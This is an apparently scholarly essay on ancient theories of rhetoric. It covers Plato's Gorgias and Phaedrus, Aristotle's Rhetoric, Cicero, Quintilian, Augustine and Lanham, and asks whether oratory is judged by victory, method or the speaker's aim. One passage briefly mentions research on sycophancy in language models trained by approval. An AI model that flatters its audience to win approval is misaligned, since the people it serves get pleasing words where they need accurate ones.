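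It is less clear whether Socrates lives up to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he too begins to speak at length, sounds rhetorical at times, and ends with a myth. Callicles accuses him of being contentious, says he is only answering to please Gorgias, and eventually stops, so Socrates has to ask and answer his own questions for a while (505c–507a). After Callicles resumes answering, Socrates argues that a popular leader must become like the people. Callicles candidly replies that this seems right but that he doesn't quite believe it (513c). Socrates blames Callicles' love of the people and predicts that he would believe it if they went over it again, more often and better. Socrates may be right, but Callicles may also have noticed that nobody has explained why imitating the people isn't enough.

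### Winning within rules

Premise 2 assumes that each practice has a single aim, but people usually have several, and some limit the others. An advocate may want to win but be unwilling to lie to the jury. She doesn't ask how the jurors would react to a false alibi, because she wouldn't offer one. Similarly, a doctor may want his fee but still not drag out the illness.

Plato gives an example of a skill with a limited aim (511d–512b). A pilot brings his passengers safely from Aegina. He knows he has saved their lives, but he can't tell which of them he has benefited, because they are no better than when they boarded. Socrates thinks some of them, whose souls are incurably corrupt, would have been better off drowning. He still calls piloting an art, and he compares it with the rhetoric that saves people in court. Perhaps an orator can likewise have an art without knowing who deserves to be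 acquitted, as long as someone else decides that.

Plato contrasts the orator with a ship's pilot. A pilot succeeds only if his passengers reach Athens, and he can't get them there by convincing them that they have arrived. An orator's success depends only on what his listeners come to think, so he can succeed even when everything he has told them is wrong, and they may never find out.

The advocate's rule against lying still lets her choose what to leave out, what to put first and how indignant to sound, and the cook did most of his damage through such choices. The rule also works only if someone enforces it or if she would rather lose than break it. So premise 2 should be amended to say that a speaker chooses what will win from among the things her other aims allow. Step 4 then becomes a matter of degree, because the audience decides everything about the speech only when the orator has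 no scruples.

### Audiences that can check

How often premise 3 holds depends on the audience, since Gorgias's orator is more persuasive than the doctor only before people who know no medicine (459a). The Assembly in the *Protagoras* was harder to fool about shipbuilding, and laughed at amateurs who gave advice on it.

Listeners can also protect themselves without becoming experts, by asking about a candidate's training and past results. Socrates says that before he and Callicles take on public building work, they should ask who taught them, whether they have ever put up a building, and whether it was any good (514a–e). Before offering themselves as public physicians, they should ask whether anyone, slave or free, has recovered because of them. A shoemaker can ask a candidate these questions without knowing any medicine. Gorgias's orator would have a much harder time persuading an Assembly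 that insisted on answers.

These questions work best when results come quickly and are easy to see, as when a wall falls down, which is often not the case in politics. Socrates compares the great leaders of Athens to caterers who fatten people up and ruin their health (518c–519a). When the illness comes, the victims blame whoever is advising them at the time and go on praising the caterers. In the same way, he says, the Athenians will blame their current advisers when the city declines, and praise Themistocles, Cimon and Pericles, who filled it with harbours, walls and tribute.

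Callicles thinks the harbours and walls show that these men were good leaders, but Socrates disagrees about what the same record proves. Premise 3 is strongest in cases like this, where the harm comes late or people can't agree on what would count as harm.

### Can persuaders explain what they do?

Socrates refuses to call rhetoric an art because orators can't say why their methods work (465a). This part of his case is the least convincing today. He says the same of cooks, and the claim was doubtful even about them. Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, thinks cooks might well be indignant to hear that they have no skilled art, and that Socrates's position looks highly implausible on the face of it. Plato even mentions Mithaecus, who wrote a book on Sicilian cookery (518b), though a recipe book may record only what usually turns out well, without explaining why.

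Researchers can now study persuasion by experiment. They might give one group of readers a message with a vivid example, give another group the same message without it, and compare how far each group's opinions move. If they do this with enough messages and enough kinds of reader, they learn which features change which readers' minds. This is close to the knowledge of the patient and of the cause that Socrates admires in medicine.

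Some persuasion succeeds without such an explanation. A language model trained by reward can become more persuasive even if no one can explain why its messages work. This is a clear example of a knack. Persuasion can therefore be a knack or a science, depending on the persuader.

But explaining a method doesn't make it beneficial. A propagandist might know from experiments exactly why frightened people stop asking questions. That knowledge would answer Socrates' objection that rhetoricians work from mere habit, but not his objection that they ignore what is good for their audience. In the *Phaedrus*, another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates allows that a speaker who understands the soul can have a real craft.

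### Which question the argument answers

If the argument is sound, nobody can define rhetoric without mentioning winning, and the only merit a speech that failed to persuade could have as rhetoric is that it might have persuaded someone else. But Socrates' conclusion depends mostly on premise 1, which he got by asking Gorgias. Someone who defines rhetoric differently can reject the conclusion without finding a mistake in the reasoning.

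Under step 5, a speech can be praised *as rhetoric* only for winning, but people can still judge it by other standards. Socrates does this when he condemns flattery for ignoring what is best. A critic could accept all five steps and still say that the cook's selective speech was a bad way to treat children, whether or not it won.

Plato's argument gives a reason to worry about training speakers to win. If a teacher rewards winning, the pupils will learn to watch the audience, and in the passage about becoming like the people, Plato predicts that they will eventually share its tastes. Research on sycophancy in language models addresses a similar worry about training by approval. But rules, scruples and alert audiences may keep Plato's prediction from coming true in a particular case, and his argument doesn't show how often that happens.

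### Does Plato condemn all rhetoric?

Readers disagree about how far Socrates means his attack to go. He seems to condemn rhetoric altogether. He tells Polus that it is base and not an art, and later says that it is of little use, if any, to someone who doesn't intend to do wrong (481b). His point that nobody can teach a crowd about justice in a short time would apply to every orator, however well-meaning.

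However, just before Socrates calls rhetoric flattery, Plato has him say that he doesn't know whether this is the rhetoric Gorgias practises (463a). That may only be politeness, but he goes on to describe a noble kind that aims to make the citizens better, says that the right sort of orator must be just (508c), and mentions a "genuine art of rhetoric" that the famous Athenian leaders lacked (517a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody in the dialogue can name a practitioner of the noble kind. It also raises the question of whether Plato's own dialogues are rhetorical in significant ways, which would make a complete ban awkward for him.

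The passages are easier to reconcile if "rhetoric" has two meanings. In the sense that Gorgias accepted at 453a, it is a skill whose only function is to persuade, and Socrates condemns all of it. In the wider sense of skilled public speaking, he leaves room for a good kind, but its success would mean improving the listeners, so premise 1 would be false of it. This reading explains why Socrates can call rhetoric base and still talk about a genuine art of rhetoric, but not how a speaker could improve a crowd he has no time to teach.

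Socrates does suggest one use for ordinary rhetorical skill. A man who has done wrong should use it to accuse himself, and should do the same to his son or friend if they have done wrong (508b), because a wrongdoer is better off being punished. But he would still have to convince the jury that he was guilty, and knowing how to win over a jury would help him do that.

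## Aristotle's case that the art is judged by its method and not by victory

Plato's argument depends on Gorgias conceding that the whole business of rhetoric is to produce persuasion. Aristotle rejects this in the first chapter of *On Rhetoric* (translated by George A. Kennedy, 2007), where he says that the function of rhetoric is "not to persuade but to see the available means of persuasion in each case" (1355b10–14). An orator can therefore do everything the art requires and still fail to persuade the audience.

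Aristotle wrote for students at his own school in Athens, and Kennedy thinks some of them may have learned from Plato to despise rhetoric. Aristotle may once have agreed with them. Ancient writers mention a lost early dialogue, the *Gryllus*, in which he argued that rhetoric is not an art. But the philosopher Christof Rapp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), suggests the dialogue may simply have listed points for and against.

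### Seeing what is persuasive

Aristotle argues in a few lines that rhetoric is an art (1354a). Everyone sometimes has to defend himself or accuse someone else. Some people do this at random and others from habit, and some of them succeed. We can find out why, and everyone would agree that finding such causes is the work of an art. This answers Plato's complaint that orators can't explain their methods, because someone who studies orators can explain the methods even if the orators can't.

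In the next chapter, Aristotle defines rhetoric as an ability to see the available means of persuasion in each case (1355b26). Kennedy takes "available" to cover whatever is potentially persuasive in the facts, the speaker's character, the audience's attitude and so on. At the bedside, this might include a neighbour who survived the same operation, the patient's trust in Gorgias, and the patient's wish to see his daughter married. Gorgias exercises the art by noticing these things. Rapp points out that Aristotle never defines rhetoric by its product, the speech. A bystander who works out what Gorgias could have said is therefore using the same ability.

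Aristotle thinks speakers persuade in three ways (1356a). They can speak so as to seem trustworthy, put the audience in a certain emotional state, or argue. Witnesses and contracts also help to win cases, but the speaker uses them rather than invents them, so Aristotle leaves them outside the art.

The arguments are either examples or enthymemes. In an example, the speaker reasons from a similar case. He might argue that because Peisistratus asked for a bodyguard before he made himself tyrant, Dionysius, who is now asking for one, must be planning the same. An enthymeme gives a reason for a conclusion and often leaves out what the audience already knows. To show that Dorieus has won a crown, the speaker need only say that he won at Olympia, because every Greek knows what the prize is.

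Aristotle then compares the orator to a doctor. Medicine's function is to bring a patient as near to health as possible, not to guarantee a cure, so a doctor can treat even an incurable patient well. In the *Topics* (I.3), his textbook on debating, Aristotle turns this into a test of competence. We say that an orator or a doctor has an adequate grasp of his art if he neglects none of the available means, even if he doesn't persuade or heal everyone.

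An orator can also win and still fail this test. He may overlook the best argument on his own side but win because his opponent lost his place and sat down.

### Cicero's distinction and Quintilian's pilot

Cicero, the Roman politician and orator, names the two standards separately in *De Inventione* (1.6), a handbook he wrote as a young man. The function of the art is to speak in a way suited to persuading, and its end is to persuade by speech. Similarly, a doctor's function is to treat the patient in a way suited to healing, and his end is to heal the patient. An orator who speaks well but loses has performed his function without achieving his end.

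Quintilian, writing more than a century later, rejects persuasion even as the end of rhetoric. In the *Institutio Oratoria* (2.17) he answers critics who say that rhetoric can't be an art because it so often misses its goal. He admits that an orator tries to win, but argues that an orator who has spoken well has done what the art demands, whatever the verdict. He compares the orator to a pilot who wants to bring his ship safely into port. If a storm carries the pilot away, he is no less a pilot, provided he kept the rudder straight. Quintilian concludes that the art lies in the act and not in the result.

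Quintilian thinks a pilot deserves praise even if his passengers don't arrive. Plato used a pilot to make nearly the opposite point, since his pilot, unlike an orator, succeeds only if his passengers arrive. Quintilian can hold his view partly because he asks more of "speaking well" than Aristotle does, and thinks only a good man can do it.

### Internal and external ends

Modern philosophers often describe Aristotle's rhetoric as having an internal end, which a practitioner must achieve to count as practising the art well, and an external end, which is what people use the art for. Rapp says that the internal end is to consider what is persuasive. The external ends include defending innocent people, convicting offenders and standing up to demagogues. He adds that the distinction isn't Aristotle's own, though Aristotle does separate a thing's function from what it is useful for.

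Philosophers who use these terms don't always classify winning the same way. Rapp's external ends are good results that an orator might get by winning. In *Deception in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Garver (1993) treats winning the audience's assent as the external end, whether or not anything good comes of it.

Garver also calls the external end "given" and the internal end "guiding". People have the given end before they learn any art, because anyone on trial wants the jury's votes. The art adds a guiding end, which is to find the available means of persuasion. An orator who has learned the art still wants to win, just as a brave soldier wants both to act bravely and for his army to win. But he now has a second goal, which is within his own power, and fewer techniques to choose from.

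Garver compares the smaller set to the rules of geometry. Beginners may use only a straight-edge and a compass, and they soon find that they can't divide every angle into three equal parts. A carpenter can do it well enough with a protractor, but he hasn't proved anything. The restriction is part of what makes the activity geometry. Garver thinks that an orator who keeps to the art can similarly give the audience arguments, while someone who only wants votes just tries to move their minds.

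Garver admits that an artful orator may lose to an unscrupulous speaker. He notes that Aristotle says something similar about courage, that the best soldiers may be men who are less brave but have nothing to lose except their lives. Garver would rather be an artful orator himself, but he might hire an unscrupulous one if he needed a lawyer.

### A speech before a bribed jury

Suppose a rope-maker is on trial for burning down a rival's warehouse and doesn't know that the rival has paid 110 of the 201 jurors to convict him. He shows that he was on Aegina the night of the fire and calls the ship's captain as a witness. He points out that the rival owed him money and could have repaid it only by selling what was in the warehouse. He speaks calmly and admits that the two men disliked each other. The 110 paid jurors vote to convict, the other 91 vote to acquit, and he loses.

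A speaker who loses because the jurors were bribed has failed by the standard of victory. Judged by method, his speech was as good as it could be if he used every persuasive point available to him, given the facts, his character and the jurors' likely feelings. In the same way, a doctor can treat a patient well even if the disease is incurable.

Suppose the captain kept a list of passengers and the rope-maker forgot to mention it. The rope-maker has overlooked an available means of persuasion, and his speech is worse for it even if an honest jury acquits him. If he had known about the bribe and been able to prove it, keeping quiet would have been a much worse mistake.

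| What the rope-maker does | The jury | By victory | By method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every good argument that the case offers | Takes the rival's bribe and convicts | Fails | Succeeds |
| Forgets the passenger list | Is honest and acquits | Succeeds | Falls short |
| Says almost nothing and pays more than his rival did | Takes his bribe and acquits | Succeeds | Fails |

If the art is judged by its method and not by victory, any speaker who loses can claim to have practiced it well. Garver quotes Francis Bacon, the English philosopher, who says that people judge a lawyer by his pleading and a pilot by his steering, but a doctor mostly by what happens to the patient. Nothing a doctor does clearly shows his ability, and Bacon thinks this uncertainty leaves room for impostors. Garver concludes more broadly that the more an internal end dominates a practice, the less we can judge the practice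 by success, and so the easier it is to fake.

Judging by method therefore works only if somebody can examine the method. Another orator can read the rope-maker's speech and notice the missing list, but most clients can't, so they have to go by results. Results are still some evidence about an advocate's method, even though a good method doesn't consist in winning. An advocate who loses forty cases in a row before forty different juries has probably been overlooking something.

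### Misuse and the sophist

Aristotle accepts that if the art consists in seeing what is persuasive, a bad man can master it (1355b2–7). He grants that someone who uses the power of speech unjustly could do great harm, but says the same is true of every good thing except virtue, and especially of the most useful ones, such as generalship. This reply is similar to Isocrates's about inherited fortunes, but more precise because it makes an exception for virtue, presumably because nobody can use justice to act unjustly.

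Aristotle also says that an orator should be able to argue both sides of a question, in order to see how matters really stand and to refute an opponent who argues unfairly. He adds that the orator shouldn't actually persuade people of what is bad. Kennedy notes that this rule appears only in a parenthesis and that Aristotle doesn't repeat it when he gives practical advice.

Aristotle holds that purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist (1355b15–21). In dialectic, his term for debate by question and answer, Greek has separate names for a skilled debater and for one who chooses to use deceptive arguments. But it calls both kinds of public speaker *rhētōr*, so the audience can't tell from the title which kind a speaker is.

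We may not be able to distinguish a sophist from an honest orator by his techniques. Garver points out that "Vote for me and I'll make you rich" can be a reasonable appeal to the voters' interests or a bribe. He thinks there is no separate art of sophistry, just as there is no art of poisoning, only the abuse of medicine. So if a sophist deceives a jury by a method that honest orators also use, we should blame him and not the method.

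Like Isocrates's reply, this doesn't answer Plato's charge that rhetoric normally does harm. Aristotle answers it better in his account of why rhetoric is useful (1355a). Some audiences can't be taught by argument from exact knowledge, so a speaker who wants to convince them has to start from what they already believe. Socrates saw the difficulty of teaching a crowd as a weakness of orators, but Aristotle sees it as a reason for people who know the truth to learn rhetoric.

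Aristotle also believes that truth and justice are naturally stronger than their opposites. In W. Rhys Roberts's translation, *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he concludes that when judges decide wrongly, the speakers have only themselves to blame. That can't be true of the rope-maker, and it fits badly with the example of the doctor who treats an incurable patient well. Rapp suggests that Aristotle may be addressing philosophers who thought rhetoric beneath them. That would make the remark easier to defend, because someone who loses a just case after never bothering to learn how to argue it does deserve some blame.

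### Speaking outside the subject

Aristotle objects to some means of persuasion, whereas Gorgias's art was neutral about them. An orator who is supposed to see every available means of persuasion could apparently include slander and weeping children, but Aristotle begins the work by attacking handbook writers for teaching such things (1354a). He complains that they explain how to arouse prejudice, pity and anger and neglect argument. He approves of courts such as the Areopagus, which tried homicides in Athens and forbade speakers to stray from the subject. He compares moving a juror to anger, envy or pity to bending a ruler just before using it.

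Aristotle thinks the problem is worse in court than in the Assembly (1354b–1355a). Citizens in the Assembly decide about their own affairs, so they have a reason to keep speakers to the point. Jurors decide about other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and, in Roberts's translation, "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them."

According to Rapp, Aristotle requires a technique to come from a systematic study of what is persuasive in the case and not to lead away from the subject. He thinks Aristotle therefore wants jurors to form a judgement about the question the court has put to them, not just to vote for the speaker. Suppose a rope-maker is accused of burning down a warehouse. If the jurors acquit him because his children are crying, they have voted without judging whether he did it.

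Aristotle can therefore criticise a technique without knowing which side used it. Gorgias couldn't, because on his account an orator can be blamed only for the cause he chooses. But relevance is a fairly weak test. A slow, detailed description of how people die of an untreated disease is relevant when a patient is deciding about surgery, so Aristotle could object to it only if it left the patient too frightened to judge.

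Aristotle's treatment of emotion complicates the ban on emotional appeals. A few pages after comparing an angry juror to a bent ruler, he lists emotion among the means of persuasion that belong to the art, and he later spends ten chapters on anger, fear, pity and other emotions. Kennedy prefers the explanation that the opening chapter describes rhetoric in an ideal city with strict laws, while the second starts again with rhetoric as people practised it.

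The philosopher Jamie Dow offers another explanation in *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Dow thinks Aristotle was attacking ready-made passages that handbook writers sold for stirring up emotion in any trial. If the evidence shows that the rope-maker's rival lied to the court, the jurors' anger at him is relevant to the case. A stock passage about the wickedness of liars would make them just as angry at an honest man. Dow's explanation has the advantage of not requiring Aristotle to change his mind between one chapter and the next.

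However, the art sometimes allows things a good man would not do. In the third book, Aristotle tells orators to attend to their delivery, "not because it is right, but because it is necessary", since audiences are corrupt. Garver cites another passage (1416b) in which Aristotle calls certain methods of attack both most artful and most unfair. Aristotle couldn't have said this if he thought the limits of the art were the same as the limits of morality.

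### How strong is the limit?

Rapp and Dow agree that Aristotle's art of rhetoric excludes some ways of winning, but they disagree about how many. Rapp thinks Aristotle wants persuasion to centre on arguments about the matter at issue. On his reading, the speaker's apparent character and the audience's emotions mostly help those arguments persuade, and the art remains neutral between true and false, or just and unjust, conclusions.

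Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, defends a stricter reading, on which Aristotle sees rhetoric as a skill in giving listeners proper grounds for conviction. Some manipulative techniques then don't count as rhetoric, however well they work. Dow (2010) applies this to logic, arguing that a speaker whose proofs don't meet certain standards of inference isn't engaged in rhetoric. On Rapp's reading, Aristotle could call such a speaker a poor orator.

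Part of the dispute concerns the Greek word *pistis*, which can mean a proof, a means of persuasion or a belief. Aristotle says that only *pisteis* (the plural) belong to the art. Dow thinks the word refers to something that deserves to convince people. He cites Aristotle's remark in *De Anima* that it is extremely hard to attain any *pistis* about the soul. Finding something that people would believe about the soul was never hard, so Aristotle must have meant something worth believing. As Dow reports, Rapp thinks that in the opening chapter Aristotle borrows the handbook writers' name for one section of a speech and then uses the word in another sense. Dow objects that the meaning would then change within two lines.

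Dow's other argument is that an orator's role in a city is to help jurors and citizens in the Assembly reach the good judgements required of them. He even thinks that an orator who manipulates jurors harms himself, because their verdict can't then show that the orator was right, just as a bent ruler can't show that a carpenter's work is straight.

This is a good point about speakers who want to know whether they are right, as Socrates claimed to, but many defendants would be satisfied with an acquittal. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that the surviving Athenian speeches are full of appeals that Aristotle thought good laws would exclude. If Dow is right, much of what Athenians heard from their best-known orators wasn't rhetoric, which is an odd result for a definition of rhetoric.

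Rapp's weaker limit is the safer one to attribute to Aristotle, who says that arguments persuade by showing something or seeming to show it (1356a). He also says that the same art covers recognising both what is persuasive and what only appears to be. This doesn't prove that he approved of bad arguments, since an orator has to recognise them to refute them. But he never plainly says that someone who uses a bad argument has stopped practising rhetoric.

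### Does winning return as the measure?

Aristotle's statement that what is persuasive is always persuasive to someone (1356b) threatens his whole case. If an argument counts as persuasive because it moves audiences, then an orator who looks for the persuasive is looking for what wins, and judging him by his method is an indirect way of judging him by victory. A chess teacher can praise a move in a game that her pupil lost, but she calls it good because moves like it tend to lead to checkmate, and nobody could explain what good chess is without mentioning checkmate. Likewise, Quintilian's pilot can't know whether he is steering well unless he knows where the port is.

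Aristotle also says that no art is about individuals. A doctor studies what is healthy for people of a certain kind, not for Socrates or Callias, and a rhetorician studies what seems true to people of a certain kind. This explains why the rope-maker's defeat doesn't count against him, since jurors usually listen to alibis. But it only changes the standard from winning to being likely to win, which was already the fairer way to state Plato's conclusion.

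Roberts's translation makes this easier to see. In it, the orator looks for ways to come as near to "success" in persuading people as the case permits. Kennedy's wording is closer to the Greek, which doesn't mention success at this point. But Roberts has a reason for his wording, because Aristotle compares the orator to a doctor, who tries to bring the patient as near to health as possible.

The problem is worse if some kinds of juror reliably acquit defendants who flatter them. Flattery is then persuasive to people of that kind, and an orator who doesn't notice this has missed an available means of persuasion. Aristotle can exclude flattery as outside the subject, but he is then relying on that ban rather than on his definition of rhetoric.

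Dow has the best reply. He argues that "persuasive" must mean something like "persuasive by reason", not just "effective". Aristotle says that rhetoric distinguishes the persuasive from the apparently persuasive, as dialectic distinguishes a real deduction from an apparent one, which looks valid but isn't. If "persuasive" meant "effective", an apparently persuasive argument would be one that looks as if it will work but doesn't, which is a different kind of failure. On Dow's reading, flattery isn't persuasive in Aristotle's sense even when it wins votes.

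The reply succeeds against the claim that winning is the only measure, because it requires an orator to find reasons, and a trick isn't a reason even if it works every time. But which reasons he should use still depends largely on the audience. Dow himself describes rhetoric as an expertise in seeing what audiences will take to be reasonable grounds, whether or not they are correct. Aristotle likewise tells speakers to argue from accepted opinions and to keep their arguments short, because he assumes the judge is a simple person (1357a).

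Aristotle can therefore define rhetoric without mentioning victory in any particular case, but he still has to mention what tends to persuade people. Suppose the rope-maker has a sound proof of his innocence that takes forty steps, and the jurors will stop following after five. Aristotle would tell him to use a shorter argument, even if it proves less. If he insists on all forty steps and an honest jury convicts him, he has spoken badly by the standard of method too. But he would not have spoken badly by declining to bring his children to court to weep, even if their tears would have won his acquittal.

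## The case that good rhetoric requires a good aim

Some ancient writers argue that a speaker who doesn't want what is good for his audience lacks part of the art of rhetoric. An early version of this view appears in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates contrasts flattery with a better kind of rhetoric. Aristotle, by contrast, allows that a bad man can master rhetoric.

### Speaking to make people better

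After classing tragedy as flattery because it aims to please, Socrates asks whether orators are any better (502d). Callicles answers that some care about the citizens and some don't. Socrates accepts the distinction and describes the noble kind of orator as striving to make the citizens' souls as good as possible and saying what is best, "whether it prove more or less pleasant to one's hearers" (503a).

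Socrates explains what he means by "good" with examples from other crafts (503e–504e). A builder gives order to a house, and a doctor gives order to a body. Order in a body is health, and order in a soul is justice and self-control. A good orator therefore always thinks about how to produce these virtues in his fellow citizens and remove their opposites.

By Socrates' standard, an orator can win a vote and still fail. Suppose he urges the Assembly to keep a treaty that has become expensive, and wins the vote by promising that Athens can rob some weaker neighbour instead. He has failed because he has made the citizens worse.

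Callicles can't name a living orator who meets this standard. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, points out that Socrates later mentions Aristides, an Athenian famous for his honesty, as a model politician (526a–b). But Socrates praises Aristides for staying just while he had power, and says nothing about his speeches. Socrates also claims to be perhaps the only Athenian who attempts the true art of politics (521d), although he avoids speaking in the Assembly.

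Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, thinks many readers overemphasize the noble orator. Callicles introduces the distinction, and Socrates develops it mainly to show that no orator, past or present, fits the description. On Dow's reading, Socrates recommends philosophical conversation with a few people at a time. He wouldn't take up public speaking, even with his own excellent motives, because he thinks the role forces anyone in it to flatter. If so, a good aim is necessary for good rhetoric but does little to keep a speech to a crowd from becoming flattery. Dow concedes that Socrates hasn't proved this, since the failure of every Athenian politician so far doesn't show that success is impossible.

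### What the *Phaedrus* requires

Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914) gives a fuller account of what a good speaker needs. Phaedrus, a young admirer of speeches, has heard that an orator needn't know what is just, only what the crowd will think is just. Socrates asks him to imagine that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Socrates knows Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears (260b–c). Socrates could then write a fine speech praising the donkey as a horse and recommending it for use in battle. Phaedrus finds this ridiculous. Socrates replies that an orator who praises evil to a city as good makes the same mistake about something more important.

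Socrates then sets conditions for speaking with art, and summarises them near the end of the dialogue (277b–c):

1. The speaker must know the truth about his subject, which includes being able to define it and divide it into its natural kinds.
2. He must know what kinds of soul there are and how each kind is apt to react.
3. He must know which kind of speech persuades which kind of soul, and why.

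The speaker also needs practice. Having studied the kinds of soul, he must be able to recognise which kind a listener has, and to tell when to speak, when to keep quiet, and when to appeal to pity (271d–272a). Socrates compares a speaker who knows only the techniques to a man who can make people vomit but doesn't know whom to treat, when, or how much (268a–c). Phaedrus agrees that such a man isn't a doctor and must have picked something up from a book.

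These are strict conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that only a philosopher could meet them. But they all concern what the speaker must know, not what he must want. Renaud reports Harvey Yunis's view that the orator's knowledge in the *Phaedrus* serves persuasion itself more than the public interest. A swindler who had studied his victims carefully could apparently satisfy the second and third conditions better than most honest people.

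Socrates brings in the speaker's aim once, when he discusses the handbooks. Tisias, an early teacher of rhetoric, described a weak but brave man who beats up a strong coward and steals his cloak (273b–c). Tisias advises both to lie in court. The coward should say that several men attacked him, and the thief should ask how a man his size could have attacked someone so strong. Socrates answers that learning to speak properly takes enormous work, which a sensible person would do to please the gods, not other people (273e). But this is a reason for wanting the art, and someone with a worse reason might also be able to learn it.

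Plato may have thought that the first condition makes a separate rule about aims unnecessary. If people who know what is good always pursue it, a speaker who knows the truth about justice will want his audience to be just. Socrates needed the same doctrine to refute Gorgias, so readers who doubted it in that argument will also doubt it in this one.

### Cicero, Quintilian and Augustine

Roman writers explicitly required the speaker to have good character. In Cicero's *De Oratore* (3.55), written in 55 BCE, the orator Crassus says that the more powerful eloquence is, the more it needs to be combined with honesty and good judgment. If we teach fluent speech to people who have neither, he says, we will be giving weapons to madmen rather than making orators.

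Quintilian builds his whole course of education on the idea that good rhetoric requires a good aim. He adopts the elder Cato's definition of the orator as a good man skilled in speaking (*Institutio Oratoria* 12.1). He insists that nobody can be an orator without being good, which is a stronger claim than that an orator ought to be good. He adds that if eloquence served crime, nature would have done better to make us all mute.

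Quintilian gives several reasons why a good orator must be a good man. He argues that learning to speak takes so much study that a mind full of greed and schemes can't manage it. He also says that bad men give themselves away and that juries trust good men. Even if a good man and a bad man had equal talent and training, which he thinks impossible, he says we would still call the good man the better orator.

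Augustine, a Christian bishop in North Africa, had once been a professor of rhetoric. In his *Confessions* he says that he was overcome by greed when he sold other people the skill of winning with words. But in the fourth book of *On Christian Doctrine* he argues that preachers should use rhetoric. Since people use it to recommend both truth and falsehood, he asks why the defenders of truth should be unarmed. If they were, liars would know how to be brief, clear and plausible, while honest speakers would tell the truth in a way that was boring and hard to believe.

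Unlike Quintilian, Augustine agrees with Gorgias that eloquence is a neutral skill, available to good and bad people alike. But he adds that Christians have a duty to use it for the truth. He says that a wicked preacher can benefit his hearers by preaching well, although a good life would give his words more weight (4.27).

Augustine also thinks a speaker should try to win. Following Cicero, he says that a speaker should teach, please and move his audience, and that victory lies in moving them. He illustrates this with a speech he gave at Caesarea, in what is now Algeria (4.24). Once a year the townspeople, including brothers, fathers and sons, divided into two sides and fought with stones for several days, often to the death. Augustine spoke against the custom as forcefully as he could. When the crowd applauded, he thought he had pleased them but achieved nothing yet, and he began to hope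 only when he saw them crying. He reports that eight years or more had passed without another fight.

### Lanham's two defences

The American literary scholar Richard Lanham calls the problem the "Q question", after Quintilian, in a 1988 essay reprinted in his book *The Electronic Word* (1993). He asks whether the perfect orator is a good person as well as a good speaker, and more generally whether training in words has anything to do with being good.

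Lanham identifies two answers. One, which he calls the weak defence, is that there are two kinds of rhetoric, a good kind that people use in good causes and a bad kind that they use in bad causes. He remarks that the good kind is always our own and the bad kind our opponents'. He thinks Quintilian relies mostly on this defence, and that teachers of the humanities have relied on it ever since.

According to the strong defence, the truth does not always exist before the argument starts. People often settle what is true by arguing under agreed rules, as a court does, and then treat the result as a fact that others can appeal to. If so, rhetoric helps make truths as well as decorate them. Lanham also hopes that people who practise arguing both sides will get used to seeing their own view as one of several, which would connect the training with a civic virtue.

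The weak defence is more familiar, but it gives Quintilian less than he wanted. If the cause alone makes a speech good, a bad man can use the same skill for a worse cause, as Gorgias said about boxers. The strong defence connects the skill with something good, but it works only for some questions. Before the Athenians argued about it, there may have been no fact about how large a fine was fair. But whether a man burned down a warehouse doesn't depend on what a jury decides, even if the jury is honest and hears both sides. Lanham's account of truth also can't settle whether arguing both sides makes students more tolerant or only more evasive, since that is a question about students.

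### Does the good orator win by definition?

Quintilian anticipates the objection that some wicked men speak brilliantly. He replies that he wouldn't call such a man an orator even if one existed, just as he wouldn't call every man who is quick with his fists brave (12.1.23).

Defining "orator" to exclude demagogues looks like a way of winning the argument by choosing the words. People who fear a brilliant demagogue will still fear him after learning that he isn't, strictly speaking, an orator, and his pupils will still ask him to teach them what he does. The French scholar Peter Ramus made a similar complaint in a 1549 book attacking Quintilian. He argued that a definition of an artist should include only the rules of his art, and that people of the worst character can be expert in any of the liberal arts.

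Quintilian is making a factual claim as well as defining a word. He spends several pages defending the characters of Demosthenes and Cicero, the most admired orators of Greece and Rome, against critics who thought them cowardly or vain. He wouldn't have needed to do this if his claim were true by definition. He also argues that bad men can't concentrate and that juries see through them, but these factual arguments are weak. Greedy people can work very hard, and nobody would worry about demagogues if juries always saw through bad men.

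Quintilian's definition is easier to defend as a rule about whom to train and honour. A medical board can strike off a doctor who poisons his patients without denying that he knows medicine well. Quintilian was a teacher describing the pupil he hoped to produce, and he could reasonably count his course a failure if that pupil turned out eloquent but dishonest. But if the definition is such a rule, "orator" is a title that people award, and Ramus can still say that the dishonest speaker has the skill.

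### Knowledge and the better liar

The *Phaedrus* has a different difficulty, because its first condition seems to help deceivers. Socrates himself says that the best way to mislead someone is to lead him from the truth to its opposite by small steps, each much like the last (261e–262c). To do this without being fooled himself, a speaker must know exactly how things resemble and differ from each other, which requires knowing what they really are. Socrates uses this to show that even a dishonest orator must know the truth.

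The argument is doubtful. A horse dealer who has never noticed that his horse is lame may sell it more convincingly than one who has. He only needs to know which horses look sound to buyers. Socrates can answer that this dealer misled the buyer by luck, since he also misled himself, but much successful persuasion may be luck of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the claim as somewhat implausible. Moore (2014) goes further and argues that the passage is itself deceptive. Socrates moves through a chain of five merely apparent similarities, which is how he says deceivers work. Moore thinks he does this to show Phaedrus that a dense argument can deceive him as easily as a flowery speech.

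If the argument does succeed, it causes more trouble for the view that good rhetoric needs a good aim. In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates asks who could lie best about three times seven hundred. An expert in arithmetic could give a wrong answer every time, whereas an ignorant man trying to lie might give the right answer by accident. Quintilian reports Cicero's boast that he had thrown darkness over the jury's eyes when he defended Cluentius, and comments that Cicero himself could see perfectly well (2.17.21). So knowing the truth isn't enough to make an orator good. He also has to want his listeners to know it, and the *Phaedrus* doesn't require that.

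### Hiding the truth in a good cause

Quintilian requires the orator to be good, but he says that a good man may sometimes have reason to keep the truth from a judge (12.1.36–45). He argues that we lie to sick children for their own good, and that nobody would blame a man for lying to a murderer about where his intended victim was. In the same way, an orator may defend someone who plotted against a tyrant by denying that there was a plot, and may defend a guilty general if the city can't win its war without him.

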